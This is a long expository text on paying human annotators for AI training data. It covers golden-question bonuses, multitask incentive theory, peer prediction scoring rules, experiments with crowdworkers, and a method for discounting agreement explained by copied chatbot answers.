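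In earlier work, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) got a much better result for two-level pay, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. They assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. If annotators could attend only to none, half or all of the items, the buyer could set the pass mark between half and all, and nobody could choose a level just above it. With enough checks, attentive annotators would almost never fail. Liu and colleagues let annotators choose any level of attention, which seems more realistic for someone working through hundreds of items.

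These rates apply when there are many checks, so they don't show which scheme is better with ten or twenty. Linear pay also gives the buyer less control over effort. In the example, an annotator paid $4.58 per correct golden answer gains exactly as much from care as it costs, but at $4.50 does best by guessing on everything. Buyers rarely know the cost of care that precisely, so to be safe they would have to pay well above their estimate.

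### Work that the bonus does not measure

In all these contracts, care is a single quantity, but most annotation takes several kinds of care, and a buyer can usually check only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't. They found that paying no bonus for good results can be the best policy, even when the employer can measure some of those results accurately and workers respond strongly to money.

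Suppose a worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not which part of the job it goes into. If only the measured part pays a bonus, however small, we should expect the worker to spend every minute on that part, because it earns more. A larger bonus can't correct this, because it makes the unmeasured part even less attractive by comparison. The harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the other parts that compete with it for attention.

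Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Some teachers may even cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers to a medical question, each with a list of references. The buyer wants the annotator to judge which answer would help a patient more and to flag any references that don't exist. The buyer can measure the flagging by planting fake references, but can't measure how carefully the annotator weighed the two explanations.

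On a fixed wage, the annotator might spend four minutes on the references and six reading the explanations. If the buyer then offers 50 cents for each fake reference found, the annotator has a reason to look up every reference twice, skim the explanations and pick whichever looks more professional. The buyer's quality reports improve because the annotator finds more fakes, but the preferences that train the reward model get worse. An annotator who is deliberately gaming the bonus would do this, but so would one who sincerely concludes that the buyer cares most about references.

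A fixed wage makes sense here only if people do reasonable work without a bonus, as the planet hunters paid by the minute did. Spammers would not, and for them even a poorly targeted bonus might work better than a fixed wage. The best policy therefore depends on whom the buyer has hired as well as on what the buyer can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even if the workers are identical. One annotator could check references for a bonus, and a second could compare the explanations for an hourly wage, with the fake references already marked. The bonus would then not draw attention away from the comparison. Splitting the job costs more, because two people have to read the same material, and it doesn't work if the tasks are hard to separate. For example, checking the facts is part of judging whether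 an argument is sound.

An employer who can't reward good work directly can also restrict what else people do with their time, for example by forbidding private business during working hours. That is difficult with annotators, most of whom work at home on their own computers. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that work at home should rely more on performance pay for this reason. For preference data, that advice conflicts with their warning about unmeasured work, because the buyer can neither watch the annotator closely nor measure the judgment it is paying for. Time-tracking software such as Hubstaff helps only a little, since it can show that a page was open but not whether the annotator thought about it.

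## Peer prediction: paying when no correct answer is known

Golden questions need a known answer, which the buyer doesn't have for most preference comparisons. Peer prediction instead has two or more people judge the same item and bases each person's pay on how their answers relate to everyone else's. The buyer doesn't need to know who was right, but does have to choose a scoring rule, and the most obvious one fails badly.

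### Paying for agreement

The obvious rule is to pay two annotators whenever their judgments match. Suppose they check chatbot answers for dangerous advice, 90% of the answers are safe, and a careful annotator is right 90% of the time. Two careful annotators are both right on 81% of the answers and both wrong on 1%, so they are paid for 82%.

Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading does just as well. A careful colleague says "safe" on 82% of items (90% of the safe ones and, by mistake, 10% of the unsafe ones), so the clicker also agrees with them 82% of the time. If 95% of items are safe, the clicker agrees 86% of the time and earns more than a careful annotator. If both annotators always click "safe", they agree on everything and earn the maximum, even though their labels give the buyer no information about the items.

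The rule works worst for "unsafe" labels, the answers a safety team needs most. In the 90% example, correct alarms and false alarms each make up 9% of all items. A careful annotator who thinks an item is unsafe therefore has only a 50% chance of being right, and a careful colleague is equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe". The annotator can expect the same pay for either answer. If unsafe items are any rarer, the annotator can expect to earn less by answering "unsafe" than by answering "safe".

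### Scoring a forecast of the other answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first fix in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method pays annotators for how well their answer predicts a colleague's, even if the two answers differ. The buyer converts each answer into a forecast of the colleague's answer and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest average score when the forecast matches what they believe. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error.

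In the example, someone who thinks an item is safe should expect a careful colleague to say "safe" 89% of the time. Someone who thinks it is unsafe should expect 50%. The buyer enters the matching forecast automatically:

- Answering "safe" enters a forecast of 89%. It earns 0.988 if the colleague says "safe" and 0.207 if not.
- Answering "unsafe" enters a forecast of 50% and earns 0.75 either way.

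An annotator who thinks the item is unsafe now averages 0.75 by saying so and 0.60 by lying. One who thinks it is safe averages 0.90 by saying so and 0.75 by lying. Honesty pays more in both cases if the colleague is honest too.

To calculate the 89% and 50%, the buyer must already know how common unsafe items are and how accurate careful people are. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, add that the method was designed for people who already have an opinion, such as customers who have used a product. An annotator has to do the work to form an opinion, and can choose not to do it.

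The method can also pay annotators more for being lazy than for being careful. If both annotators always click "safe", each earns 0.988 per item, while two careful annotators average 0.875. Neither lazy annotator can earn more by changing strategy alone, so game theorists call this an equilibrium. Much of the later research tries to make the honest equilibrium pay more than the others.

### Asking annotators to predict each other

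*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two options for a buyer who lacks prior knowledge. The buyer can ask the annotators for it, or give each annotator many similar items and learn from the pattern of answers.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks the annotators. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The prediction earns a score for accuracy. The answer earns

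ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore pays well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

Suppose a large group of careful annotators judges an unsafe item, and about 90% say "unsafe". Those people predict that 50% will agree with them, while the other 10% predict that 11% will say "unsafe", so the geometric average of the predictions is about 43%. "Unsafe" scores ln(0.90 ÷ 0.43), or 0.74, and "safe" scores −1.67. People who see something alarming tend to expect others to underestimate how many saw it too, which gives them a reason to report it.

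The original proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires infinitely many people to answer the same question, but buyers usually pay only a few people per comparison. Later versions work with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in one of them, blind agreement earns the highest possible reward. Asking for predictions also makes the task longer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, doubt that such methods will catch on, because the forms are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

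### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh give each annotator several items and ask only for answers. Two annotators gain a point if they agree on an item they both judged. They lose a point if one's answer to a second item matches the other's answer to a third. Answers to unrelated items can match only by chance or habit, so the penalty offsets the points two people would earn by agreeing without looking at the items.

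Two careful annotators agree on the same item 82% of the time. Each also says "safe" 82% of the time, so on different items both say "safe" 67.24% of the time (0.82 × 0.82) and both say "unsafe" 3.24% of the time (0.18 × 0.18), for a total agreement of 70.48%. Their average score is 0.82 − 0.7048, or about 0.115. Two people who always click "safe" agree on every pair of items, same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who clicks at random also averages zero, whatever their colleague does.

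| What the two annotators do | Simple agreement | Forecast score | Agreement after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 0.82 | 0.875 | 0.115 |
| One always says "safe", the other is careful (score of the first) | 0.82 | 0.847 | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 1 | 0.988 | 0 |
| Both judge carefully, then give the opposite answer | 0.82 | 0.723 | 0.115 |

The subtraction also gives annotators a reason to report unsafe items. A careful annotator who thinks an item is unsafe averages 0.32 points for saying so and −0.32 for saying "safe", because each extra "safe" raises the blind agreement that the buyer deducts.

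Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume each item has only two possible answers, that careful people are right more than half the time, and that the items look alike until someone studies them. The annotators must not know who their colleague is, or they could collude.

In the previous section's example, care cost an annotator 18.33 cents an item, so the buyer would have to pay about $1.59 a point to cover it. Without any golden questions, a careful annotator would then earn an average of $18.33 for 100 items and a careless one would average nothing. Luck would move the careful annotator's total by several dollars either way, and some careless annotators would end up owing money. The price per point also depends on how rare unsafe items are. If only 1% of items were unsafe, careful work would score an average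 of 0.013 points an item, and each point would have to be worth over $14.

Buyers seldom know how much they must pay for careful answers. Yang Liu and Yiling Chen's *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2017) describes how a buyer can learn the right price over time. The buyer offers a price, uses the answers to estimate how many people took care at that price, and adjusts the next offer. This finds a good price only if the scores reflect how careful people were.

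### More than two answers

Many rating tasks use a scale, and subtraction can then reward people for merging grades. Suppose annotators grade answers as poor, fair or good. Half the grades are "good", a quarter are "fair" and a quarter are "poor". When one careful annotator says "poor" or "fair", a careful colleague says "poor" 40% of the time, "fair" 40% and "good" 20%. When one says "good", the other agrees 80% of the time.

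Honest grading scores 0.225 after subtraction. But if both annotators write "poor" for both "poor" and "fair", their score rises to 0.30, so they earn more while giving the buyer less information.

Shnayder and colleagues' remedy is called correlated agreement. For every pair of answers i and j, it compares how often two people give that pair on the same item with how often they would do so by chance:

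Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j)

If Δ is positive, the pair counts as a match. In the example, "poor" and "fair" count as a match, so honest graders already get 0.30 and gain nothing by merging the two. When there are only two possible answers and careful annotators tend to agree, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how common the problem is in 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other, covering 104 questions. Plain subtraction is safe only if seeing one person's answer makes every different answer less likely from another person. That was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

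Correlated agreement guarantees that no strategy pays more than honest work and that answering without looking pays less. It can't always stop people from merging similar answers, because merging sometimes pays as much as honesty. If "monkey" and "ape" match the same set of answers, for example, an annotator can use either word for both animals and earn the same pay. The buyer also has to know which answers tend to go together, or estimate this from the data. The number of items needed for that estimate grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so five grades could take about 16 times as many items as two.

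People's opinions can be more fine-grained than a yes/no question lets them report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers people who judge an essay's quality as a number but can report only "high" or "low". Payment rules that reward honesty when people have only two possible opinions generally fail here, because people close to the dividing line may gain by misreporting. Many preference comparisons are similar, since annotators have to pick one answer even when they find the two almost equally good.

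### Scores as shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) argue in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that these different rules work because each in effect pays for mutual information, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's. One version of this measure adds up the absolute values of Δ for all pairs of answers. In the safe/unsafe example, each of the four pairs has an absolute value of 0.0576, so the total is 0.23, exactly twice the score after subtraction.

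The data processing inequality implies that altering a judgment without new information can't make it more informative about a colleague's answer. Guessing on some items, merging grades or always giving the popular answer can only lose information. If pay rises with the information an annotator's answers share with a colleague's, honest reporting is therefore the best-paid strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck also describe rules under which, with enough items, an annotator can't gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

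Honesty is still not the only equilibrium. If everyone else clicks at random, a careful annotator's answers share no information with theirs and earn zero. Suppose instead that the buyer pays $1.59 a point, but the other annotators judge only half of the items carefully and guess the rest. A fully careful annotator then averages about 9 cents an item for work that costs 18 cents, and does better by guessing too. Kong and Schoenebeck show that each annotator has a threshold, and works carefully only if they expect enough of the others to do so.

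Dasgupta and Ghosh propose mixing in a few trusted annotators who are always careful. They prove that any share of trusted people, however small, can stop random clicking from being an equilibrium if the reward is large enough. If 1% of colleagues are trusted and the rest click at random, careful work scores only about 0.001 per item, so each point has to be worth about $159. At that rate, the buyer pays more than $18 per item once everyone works carefully.

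Everyone could also judge carefully and then report the opposite. This earns the same as honesty, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule can prevent it in general unless the buyer knows something beforehand about the likely answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and unlikely. It could happen by accident if everyone misread a scale on which 1 is the best grade, but a few golden questions would reveal the mistake.

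### Cheap signals

All of these proofs assume that an annotator either studies the item or learns nothing about it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can learn a lot about an item at a glance. A student grading an essay notices its length, formatting and spelling mistakes before reading the argument. These signals take almost no effort to observe, and everyone sees the same ones.

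Suppose the safety annotators all say "unsafe" when a chatbot answer is longer than 100 words, and half of the answers are. They agree on every item and their blind agreement is 50%, so they score 0.5 after subtraction. At $1.59 a point, this shortcut pays 80 cents an item for no work. Careful work scores 0.115 and pays 18 cents an item, which just covers the cost of the effort.

Subtraction can't remove this kind of agreement because the answers vary from item to item and share information, although that information is about length. A buyer who doesn't know what careful answers should look like can't distinguish this agreement from agreement between careful annotators. Gao and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the annotators' reports, and designed to work without such knowledge, there are situations where all annotators would be better off using an easy signal like length.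 The proof uses the case where the easy signal produces answers as consistent as careful judgments do, so both earn the same but the easy signal takes less effort.

A buyer might try to solve this by having an expert check some items and using peer scores for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared that with a simpler scheme, in which the buyer pays for checked items according to the expert's answer and pays a flat amount for all others. They found that using peer scores can increase the number of checks needed.

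To see why, suppose the buyer scores the annotator on checked items against an expert who is also right 90% of the time, and pays $10 a point. Careful work then earns an average of $1.15 per checked item, and judging by length earns nothing.

If the other items earn flat pay, an annotator only has to compare the expected $1.15 with the 18 cents that care costs. Taking care pays off if the expert checks at least 16% of items, whatever the other annotators do.

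Now suppose the buyer also pays $10 a point for peer scores on unchecked items, and all the annotators are judging by length. Each earns $5 on every unchecked item. An annotator who switches to careful work loses that $5, because their answers no longer match the others'. The expert would have to check about 81% of items before everyone was better off being careful, and about 84% before a single annotator would abandon the shortcut alone. Cutting the peer payment to $1 a point lowers the 81% to 37%, which is still more than twice the share needed with flat pay.

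Gao and colleagues prove that this holds for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the answers, with a mild condition on some of them. The result doesn't cover Miller's method, which needs that prior knowledge, or Prelec's original version, which needs an infinite number of people.

### Answers to the cheap-signal objection

Gao and colleagues ask for a strong guarantee, namely that careful work should be the best arrangement for everyone. If annotators already expect each other to be careful, peer scores can keep them careful without any checks. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in simulations that convert peer scores into an equivalent number of expert checks. The scores were equivalent to few checks when annotators made little effort, because their answers were too noisy to compare, and to more checks as effort rose. Peer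 prediction may therefore be better at maintaining good work than at producing it.

Annotators also have to settle on the same shortcut, because they may not agree much if one judges by length and another by politeness. But some shortcuts, such as pasting in a chatbot's answer, are obvious enough to need no discussion. Annotators can also talk to each other, as the planet hunters did on online forums when they noticed how well the task paid.

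Shnayder and colleagues respond that low-effort signals are harmless if careful judgments score higher. That requires careful people to agree strongly and give answers that vary enough between items. With yes/no answers, the highest possible score is 0.5, which judging by length already reaches in the example. Careful work can therefore at best equal a shortcut that splits the items in half and looks the same to everyone. It could beat a shortcut that people see less consistently.

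Another reply is to change what annotators report. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) assumes that people who do the work also know what people who skip it would say. A careful grader can report a grade for the essay and, optionally, the grade that someone skimming it would give. This lets the buyer tell judgments that took effort from those that didn't. The assumption seems reasonable when the shortcut is grading by essay length, but a careful annotator may not know what a chatbot would say without asking it.

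If the buyer can also see the signal that annotators use as a shortcut, it can limit comparisons to items where that signal is the same. Among long answers, the people judging by length always say "unsafe", so they score zero. Careful annotators still earn 0.115 if length has nothing to do with safety. In Kong and Schoenebeck's terms, the buyer pays for conditional mutual information. Researchers have tested a version that conditions on chatbot answers. The method works only for shortcuts the buyer has already thought of.

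Gao and colleagues mention a design by de Alfaro and others (2015) that arranges people in layers. Experts check the top layer, and everyone else is scored against the layer above. The expert checks force the top layer to be careful, so the next layer must be careful to match it, and so on down. This makes careful work the only equilibrium, but people must know which layer they are in and trust that those above them are working carefully.

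The simpler remedy of expert checks plus flat pay works well for peer grading, where a teaching assistant can grade some essays, but it is harder to apply to preferences. An expert can say whether an answer contains dangerous advice, but has no special authority on whether the public would like it. Liu and colleagues also found that checking preferences against experts could take hundreds of items per annotator. This alternative to peer prediction is therefore weakest for preferences, where buyers would most like to use peer prediction.

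### Comparing pairs of answers

Preference comparisons also break the assumption that the items are alike. If people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, so comparisons of the three answers are connected. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a rule that uses this connection.

Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carla compares C and A. If Ana prefers A, that suggests A is good and B is bad, so C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ben's answer therefore fits Ana's if he prefers C to B, and Carla's fits if she prefers A to C. Ana gains two points if both answers fit hers, loses two if neither does, and gets zero otherwise. Each person has to make only one comparison.

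Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way pays more. The buyer may need up to six times as many comparisons to complete the triangles in their construction. They also applied their rules to existing data on people's sushi preferences and music listening. The data did not fit their assumptions perfectly, but honesty still had the stronger incentive.

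The main assumption is that everyone's preferences come from the same underlying pattern, with random variation between people. The pattern must also be consistent, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Before they see the answers, annotators must have no idea which one others will favour.

An annotator who knows what most people prefer has a reason to lie when her own preference differs. Suppose Ana knows that most people like long answers, and that A is the longest answer and B the shortest. If people prefer C to B 73% of the time, and C to A only 27% of the time, Ana gains an average of 0.92 points by choosing A and loses an average of 0.92 by choosing B, even if she prefers B.

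Signals that take little effort to judge, such as length, are a problem here too. People who all judge by length produce a perfectly consistent ranking and average two-thirds of a point each, the most any group can average under this rule. Honest people with varied tastes will average less.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a payment rule for RLHF preference data called acyclic peer agreement. They model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to answer honestly, and define three properties that a good payment rule should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. In the abstract, they write only that they "hope to prove" that their rule can satisfy all three, so it does not yet have a proven guarantee.

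### Underpaying minority views

Honest people with unusual tastes can lose money under peer prediction even if they never skip an item. Suppose 80% of annotators share one taste and 20% have exactly the opposite taste. The buyer shuffles the two answers on the screen, so blind agreement is 50%. After subtracting that 50%, an honest member of the majority averages 0.3 points and an honest dissenter averages −0.3. Someone clicking at random averages zero, so the dissenter would do better by not reading the answers, and best by copying the majority.

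Dasgupta and Ghosh's theory doesn't cover this, because they assume each item has a correct answer that careful people usually find. Some other rules penalize dissenters less. Under Bayesian truth serum, if everyone knows that 20% of people prefer the shorter answer, the predicted share matches the actual share, so choosing that answer scores ln(1), which is zero. The majority's choice also scores zero, so nobody is penalized for being in the minority, but there is no reward for honesty either.

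A buyer who bases pay on mutual information can pay dissenters in full. Someone who always disagrees with a colleague is just as predictable as someone who always agrees, so their answers share just as much information with the colleague's. But the buyer has to learn each annotator's pattern separately, which takes many shared items. The buyer would also pay the full rate to anyone who deliberately picks the worse answer every time, because their record looks exactly like a sincere dissenter's.

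Agreement doesn't always reflect a real preference, either. When people make up opinions on the spot, they draw on cues in the context, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. If two annotators take the same cue from the wording of a question, they will agree and a peer score will reward them. Annotators who ignore the cue may lose money.

A buyer who wants annotators to match its own judgment, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, can use that judgment for expert checks. Peer prediction is more appealing to a buyer who wants to know what a varied public thinks, but it also harms that buyer most if dissenters learn to hide their views.

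### Annotators with other motives

Peer prediction assumes that annotators care about their pay and not about what the buyer does with the answers. Shnayder and colleagues exclude a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies annotators who do want to influence the final model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), there is a trade-off between protecting against such annotators and the quality of the model.

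Peer scoring does penalise this kind of lie, but the penalty can be small. Under the subtraction rule at $1.59 a point, an annotator who recognises a dangerous answer but marks it "safe" loses about $1.02 on average. They can still work honestly on every other item and keep the rest of their pay.

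## Tests of peer prediction on people and on answers copied from AI

The proofs behind peer prediction don't show which equilibrium people will settle on. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) acknowledge in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in the original method. Experiments with people have had mixed results.

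### Fourteen ways to motivate workers

Shaw, Horton and Chen ran an early test on Mechanical Turk in 2011, comparing fourteen social and financial schemes for motivating workers on a content analysis task (answering set questions about some material). The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Two of the schemes each raised that average by almost half an answer, or more than a fifth. In one, the researchers told workers that a Bayesian truth serum would decide their bonus, and in the other they threatened workers with a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Most of the other schemes had weak effects.

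The bonuses were only about 3 cents, so it is hard to believe that many workers thought through a logarithmic scoring rule to earn them. The two successful schemes also have very different mathematics, since the truth serum can reward an unpopular answer, while a penalty for disagreement encourages people to guess the popular one. If workers had been responding to the mathematics, the schemes should have had different effects.

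Both schemes make workers think about how other people will answer, which may lead them to reread the material or reconsider a hasty answer. If this is why the schemes worked, a buyer could get the same benefit by asking annotators to predict their colleagues' answers, without calculating any peer scores. The results could also be due to chance. If fourteen schemes all did nothing, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would look effective by the usual 5% standard.

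### A game about Halloween sweets

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers to play a repeated game. To make sure players understood the payments, they had everyone go through an 11-page tutorial and pass a quiz first.

In the story, a group of children visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet at random and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to what the others say. In the first version, three players played 20 rounds together under these payments:

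| Player's claim | Another player claims M&M's | Another player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Each player received $1 for taking part, plus their average payment per round.

Honesty is an equilibrium here. A player who gets M&M's can infer a 59% chance that another player did too. If the others are honest, she earns an average of 92 cents by saying "M&M's" and 67 cents by lying. A player with gummy bears averages 90 cents by being honest and 57 cents by lying. But if all three always say "M&M's", each earns $1.50 a round.

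Players couldn't talk to each other, but many groups discovered this because the screen summarised what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The share of games in which everyone was always claiming M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone being honest.

In the second version, the researchers tried to make coordination harder by paying $1.50 for any match and 10 cents for any mismatch, so that neither sweet was the obvious choice. Players settled on gummy bears in 36% of games, apparently because gummy bears were slightly more common and therefore easier to agree on.

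The third and fourth versions had four players, and each player's payment depended on what all three others said. In the third, a player could always earn more by breaking away from a unanimous group. In the fourth, unanimous groups earned only 15 cents a round, while honest groups averaged 50 cents. Both versions nearly eliminated unanimous claims, but no game ended with everyone honest. Over half of the players in the third version chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated rule rewarded.

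Another group got 90 cents a round whatever they said. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15% to 20% in the first, third and fourth versions. Peer prediction seems to have given people who would otherwise have been honest a reason to look for more profitable answers.

This comparison is weaker evidence against using peer prediction for annotation than it looks. Telling the clown the truth took no effort, whereas judging an answer carefully takes time that flat pay doesn't reward. The people on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment wasn't the only difference. The instructions presented false claims as acceptable, which a buyer of training data wouldn't do. The researchers suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honest answers take much more effort than strategic ones. They also used an older kind of rule than Dasgupta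 and Ghosh's subtraction rule, under which players who always say "M&M's" would score zero.

### Reporting a walk in Germany

In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance* (2023), Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues compared peer-based pay with fixed pay for data that takes some effort to collect. They recruited 691 people through the German platform Clickworker. Participants went for a walk or light run of 15 to 20 minutes, measured it with a phone app, and typed in seven figures, including distance, pace and calories burned. Everyone received €1.05 and a chance to win one of ten €50 prizes.

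For 90 people, the chance of winning was the same whatever they reported. Another 100 also had a fixed chance but had to upload a screenshot from the app, so the researchers could use their figures to approximate honest data. For the remaining 501, the chance depended on a peer score.

Nobody else can observe a person's walk, so the researchers had to choose each person's peers from the data. To score someone's distance, they found the 50 people whose other six figures were most similar to that person's. They divided the share of these peers who reported a similar distance by the share of all participants who did, and the score was the natural logarithm of the result. If 20% of the peers and 10% of all participants reported a similar distance, the score would be ln(2), or 0.69. If 5% of the peers did, it would be −0.69.

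The researchers measured quality by how far a group's average figures were from those of the screenshot group. In the full sample, the groups with peer-based pay and fixed pay were both four to five standard deviations away, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.80). A few absurd entries, including a claim to have burned 283,500 calories, produced most of the gap from the screenshot group. After the researchers removed extreme outliers and invalid screenshots, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations with peer-based pay and 0.19 with fixed pay. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and removing the outliers excluded about a fifth of the people in both groups, the people a quality payment should have influenced.

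The experiment was too small to be conclusive. The researchers calculated that it had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they found, and that they would have needed around 1,800 people per group. They had planned to assign people at random, but the platform struggled to recruit enough participants, so they filled the groups one after another. The peer-paid group walked between November and March, and the fixed-pay group between March and May. About 64% of those who opened the peer-paid study completed it, compared with 81% for fixed pay, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people.

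The incentive was also weak. With ten prizes for 501 people, a chance in the lottery was worth about €1 on average, so even someone who doubled their odds would gain only about another euro. In the peer-paid group, 95% thought truthful reporting was the best strategy, but so did 97% of those on fixed pay, whose chances didn't depend on it. The quality measure may also have missed some cheating because it compares averages. Someone who stayed at home and invented a typical walk would look like a good contributor.

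### Removing the agreement a chatbot explains

None of these experiments gave participants a chatbot, which lets people agree without doing the work, in a way that subtracting blind agreement can't correct. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the buyer collect chatbot answers to the same items and give credit only for agreement that these answers don't explain. They call their rule conditioned correlated agreement. It works as follows:

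1. The buyer has a chatbot answer all the items, or a sample of them, and groups the items by its answer.
2. Within each group, the buyer works out which pairs of answers count as matches, as in ordinary correlated agreement.
3. For each item an annotator judged, the buyer picks a random colleague who also judged it. The annotator gains a point if their answers match.
4. The annotator loses a point if the same answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item from the same group.
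5. The buyer averages the points within each group and combines the averages, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose annotators choose between answers A and B, and most people prefer A on half of the items. A careful annotator chooses the majority's answer 90% of the time. A chatbot does so 80% of the time, and on each item it gives the same answer to the buyer and to every annotator who copies from it.

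| Who is compared | Ordinary subtraction | After grouping by the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |
| A copier and a careful annotator | 0.24 | 0 |

Ordinary subtraction pays copiers best. When items are grouped by the chatbot's answer, a copier says "A" to every item in the "A" group, so they match a colleague just as often on different items as on the same one, and their score is about zero. Careful annotators choose "A" on only 74% of those items, and they score because they tend to agree on which items are the exceptions.

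Real chatbots don't repeat themselves this exactly. If each run gives the chatbot's usual answer only 90% of the time, the buyer's copy no longer explains everything the copiers have in common. Two careful annotators then score 0.25 and two copiers 0.12, a smaller gap than when every run gives the same answer.

### The conditions, and the problem of blending

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees under different conditions. The stronger one covers every way of using a chatbot. It requires that a copier's answer add almost no information about the correct answer beyond what the buyer's own chatbot answer provides, and that two copiers have almost no reason to agree beyond what the buyer's chatbot answer explains.

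The weaker guarantee covers only "naive strategies", in which people judge some items carefully and copy or guess on the rest. It holds if, after allowing for the buyer's chatbot answers, the answers of two careful people have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful person. Both guarantees also assume that the items are alike and that the buyer knows which pairs of answers count as matches.

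The weaker guarantee does not cover annotators who blend their own judgment with a chatbot's. Suppose annotators read every item, check the chatbot's answer, and flag an item if either they or the chatbot would flag it. The researchers construct a case in which this pays more than reporting one's own judgment. With one choice of numbers that fits their construction, two honest annotators score 0.28 and two who blend score 0.32, because the blended answers are more predictable than the honest ones.

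The researchers seem too optimistic in regarding such strategies as complex, impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. An annotator who reads two answers, can't decide, and uses a chatbot's opinion to choose is blending its judgment with their own without trying to beat the score. For a buyer of preference data, this could matter more than plain copying, because the annotator did the work and the result is still partly the chatbot's opinion.

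To see which conditions hold in practice, the researchers used two existing collections of human judgments. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers, each compared on a five-point scale by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral) answered every item three times. One set of their answers served as the buyer's sample, and the others simulated workers who copy from AI.

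The condition for the stronger guarantee generally failed, because two sets of answers from one model usually had something in common that a third set didn't explain. The condition for the weaker guarantee mostly held, as long as the buyer sampled the same model as the copier. Two copiers had more in common than two people in only one of 100 combinations of models and labels.

That important exception arose when everyone used GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, on preference comparisons. Two GPT-4 copiers scored 0.256 on the researchers' measure of shared information, while two people scored 0.225. Annotators would therefore earn more if they all copied from GPT-4 than if they all judged carefully, even though the buyer had sampled the right model. Annotators can now use much stronger models than any of these five.

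### Detecting simulated copiers

The researchers then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheats and checked whether the scores could identify them. Up to 20% copied from a chatbot, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a real annotator would score higher than a cheat if the buyer picked one of each at random. Scores that couldn't distinguish them would give 50%. Both the copiers and the buyer used GPT-4 in this test.

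| Judgment | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Offensive | 80% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Toxic | 60% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Preference | 65% | 70% | 68% | 85% |

The third method, an older one by Dawid and Skene, estimates the correct answers and each annotator's error rates together. For the three labels, the new rule was only slightly better than ordinary correlated agreement. It helped most with preferences, where the older methods ranked copiers above real annotators more often than not in their worst tenth of trials. The new rule ranked at least about 77% of pairs correctly in nine-tenths of trials.

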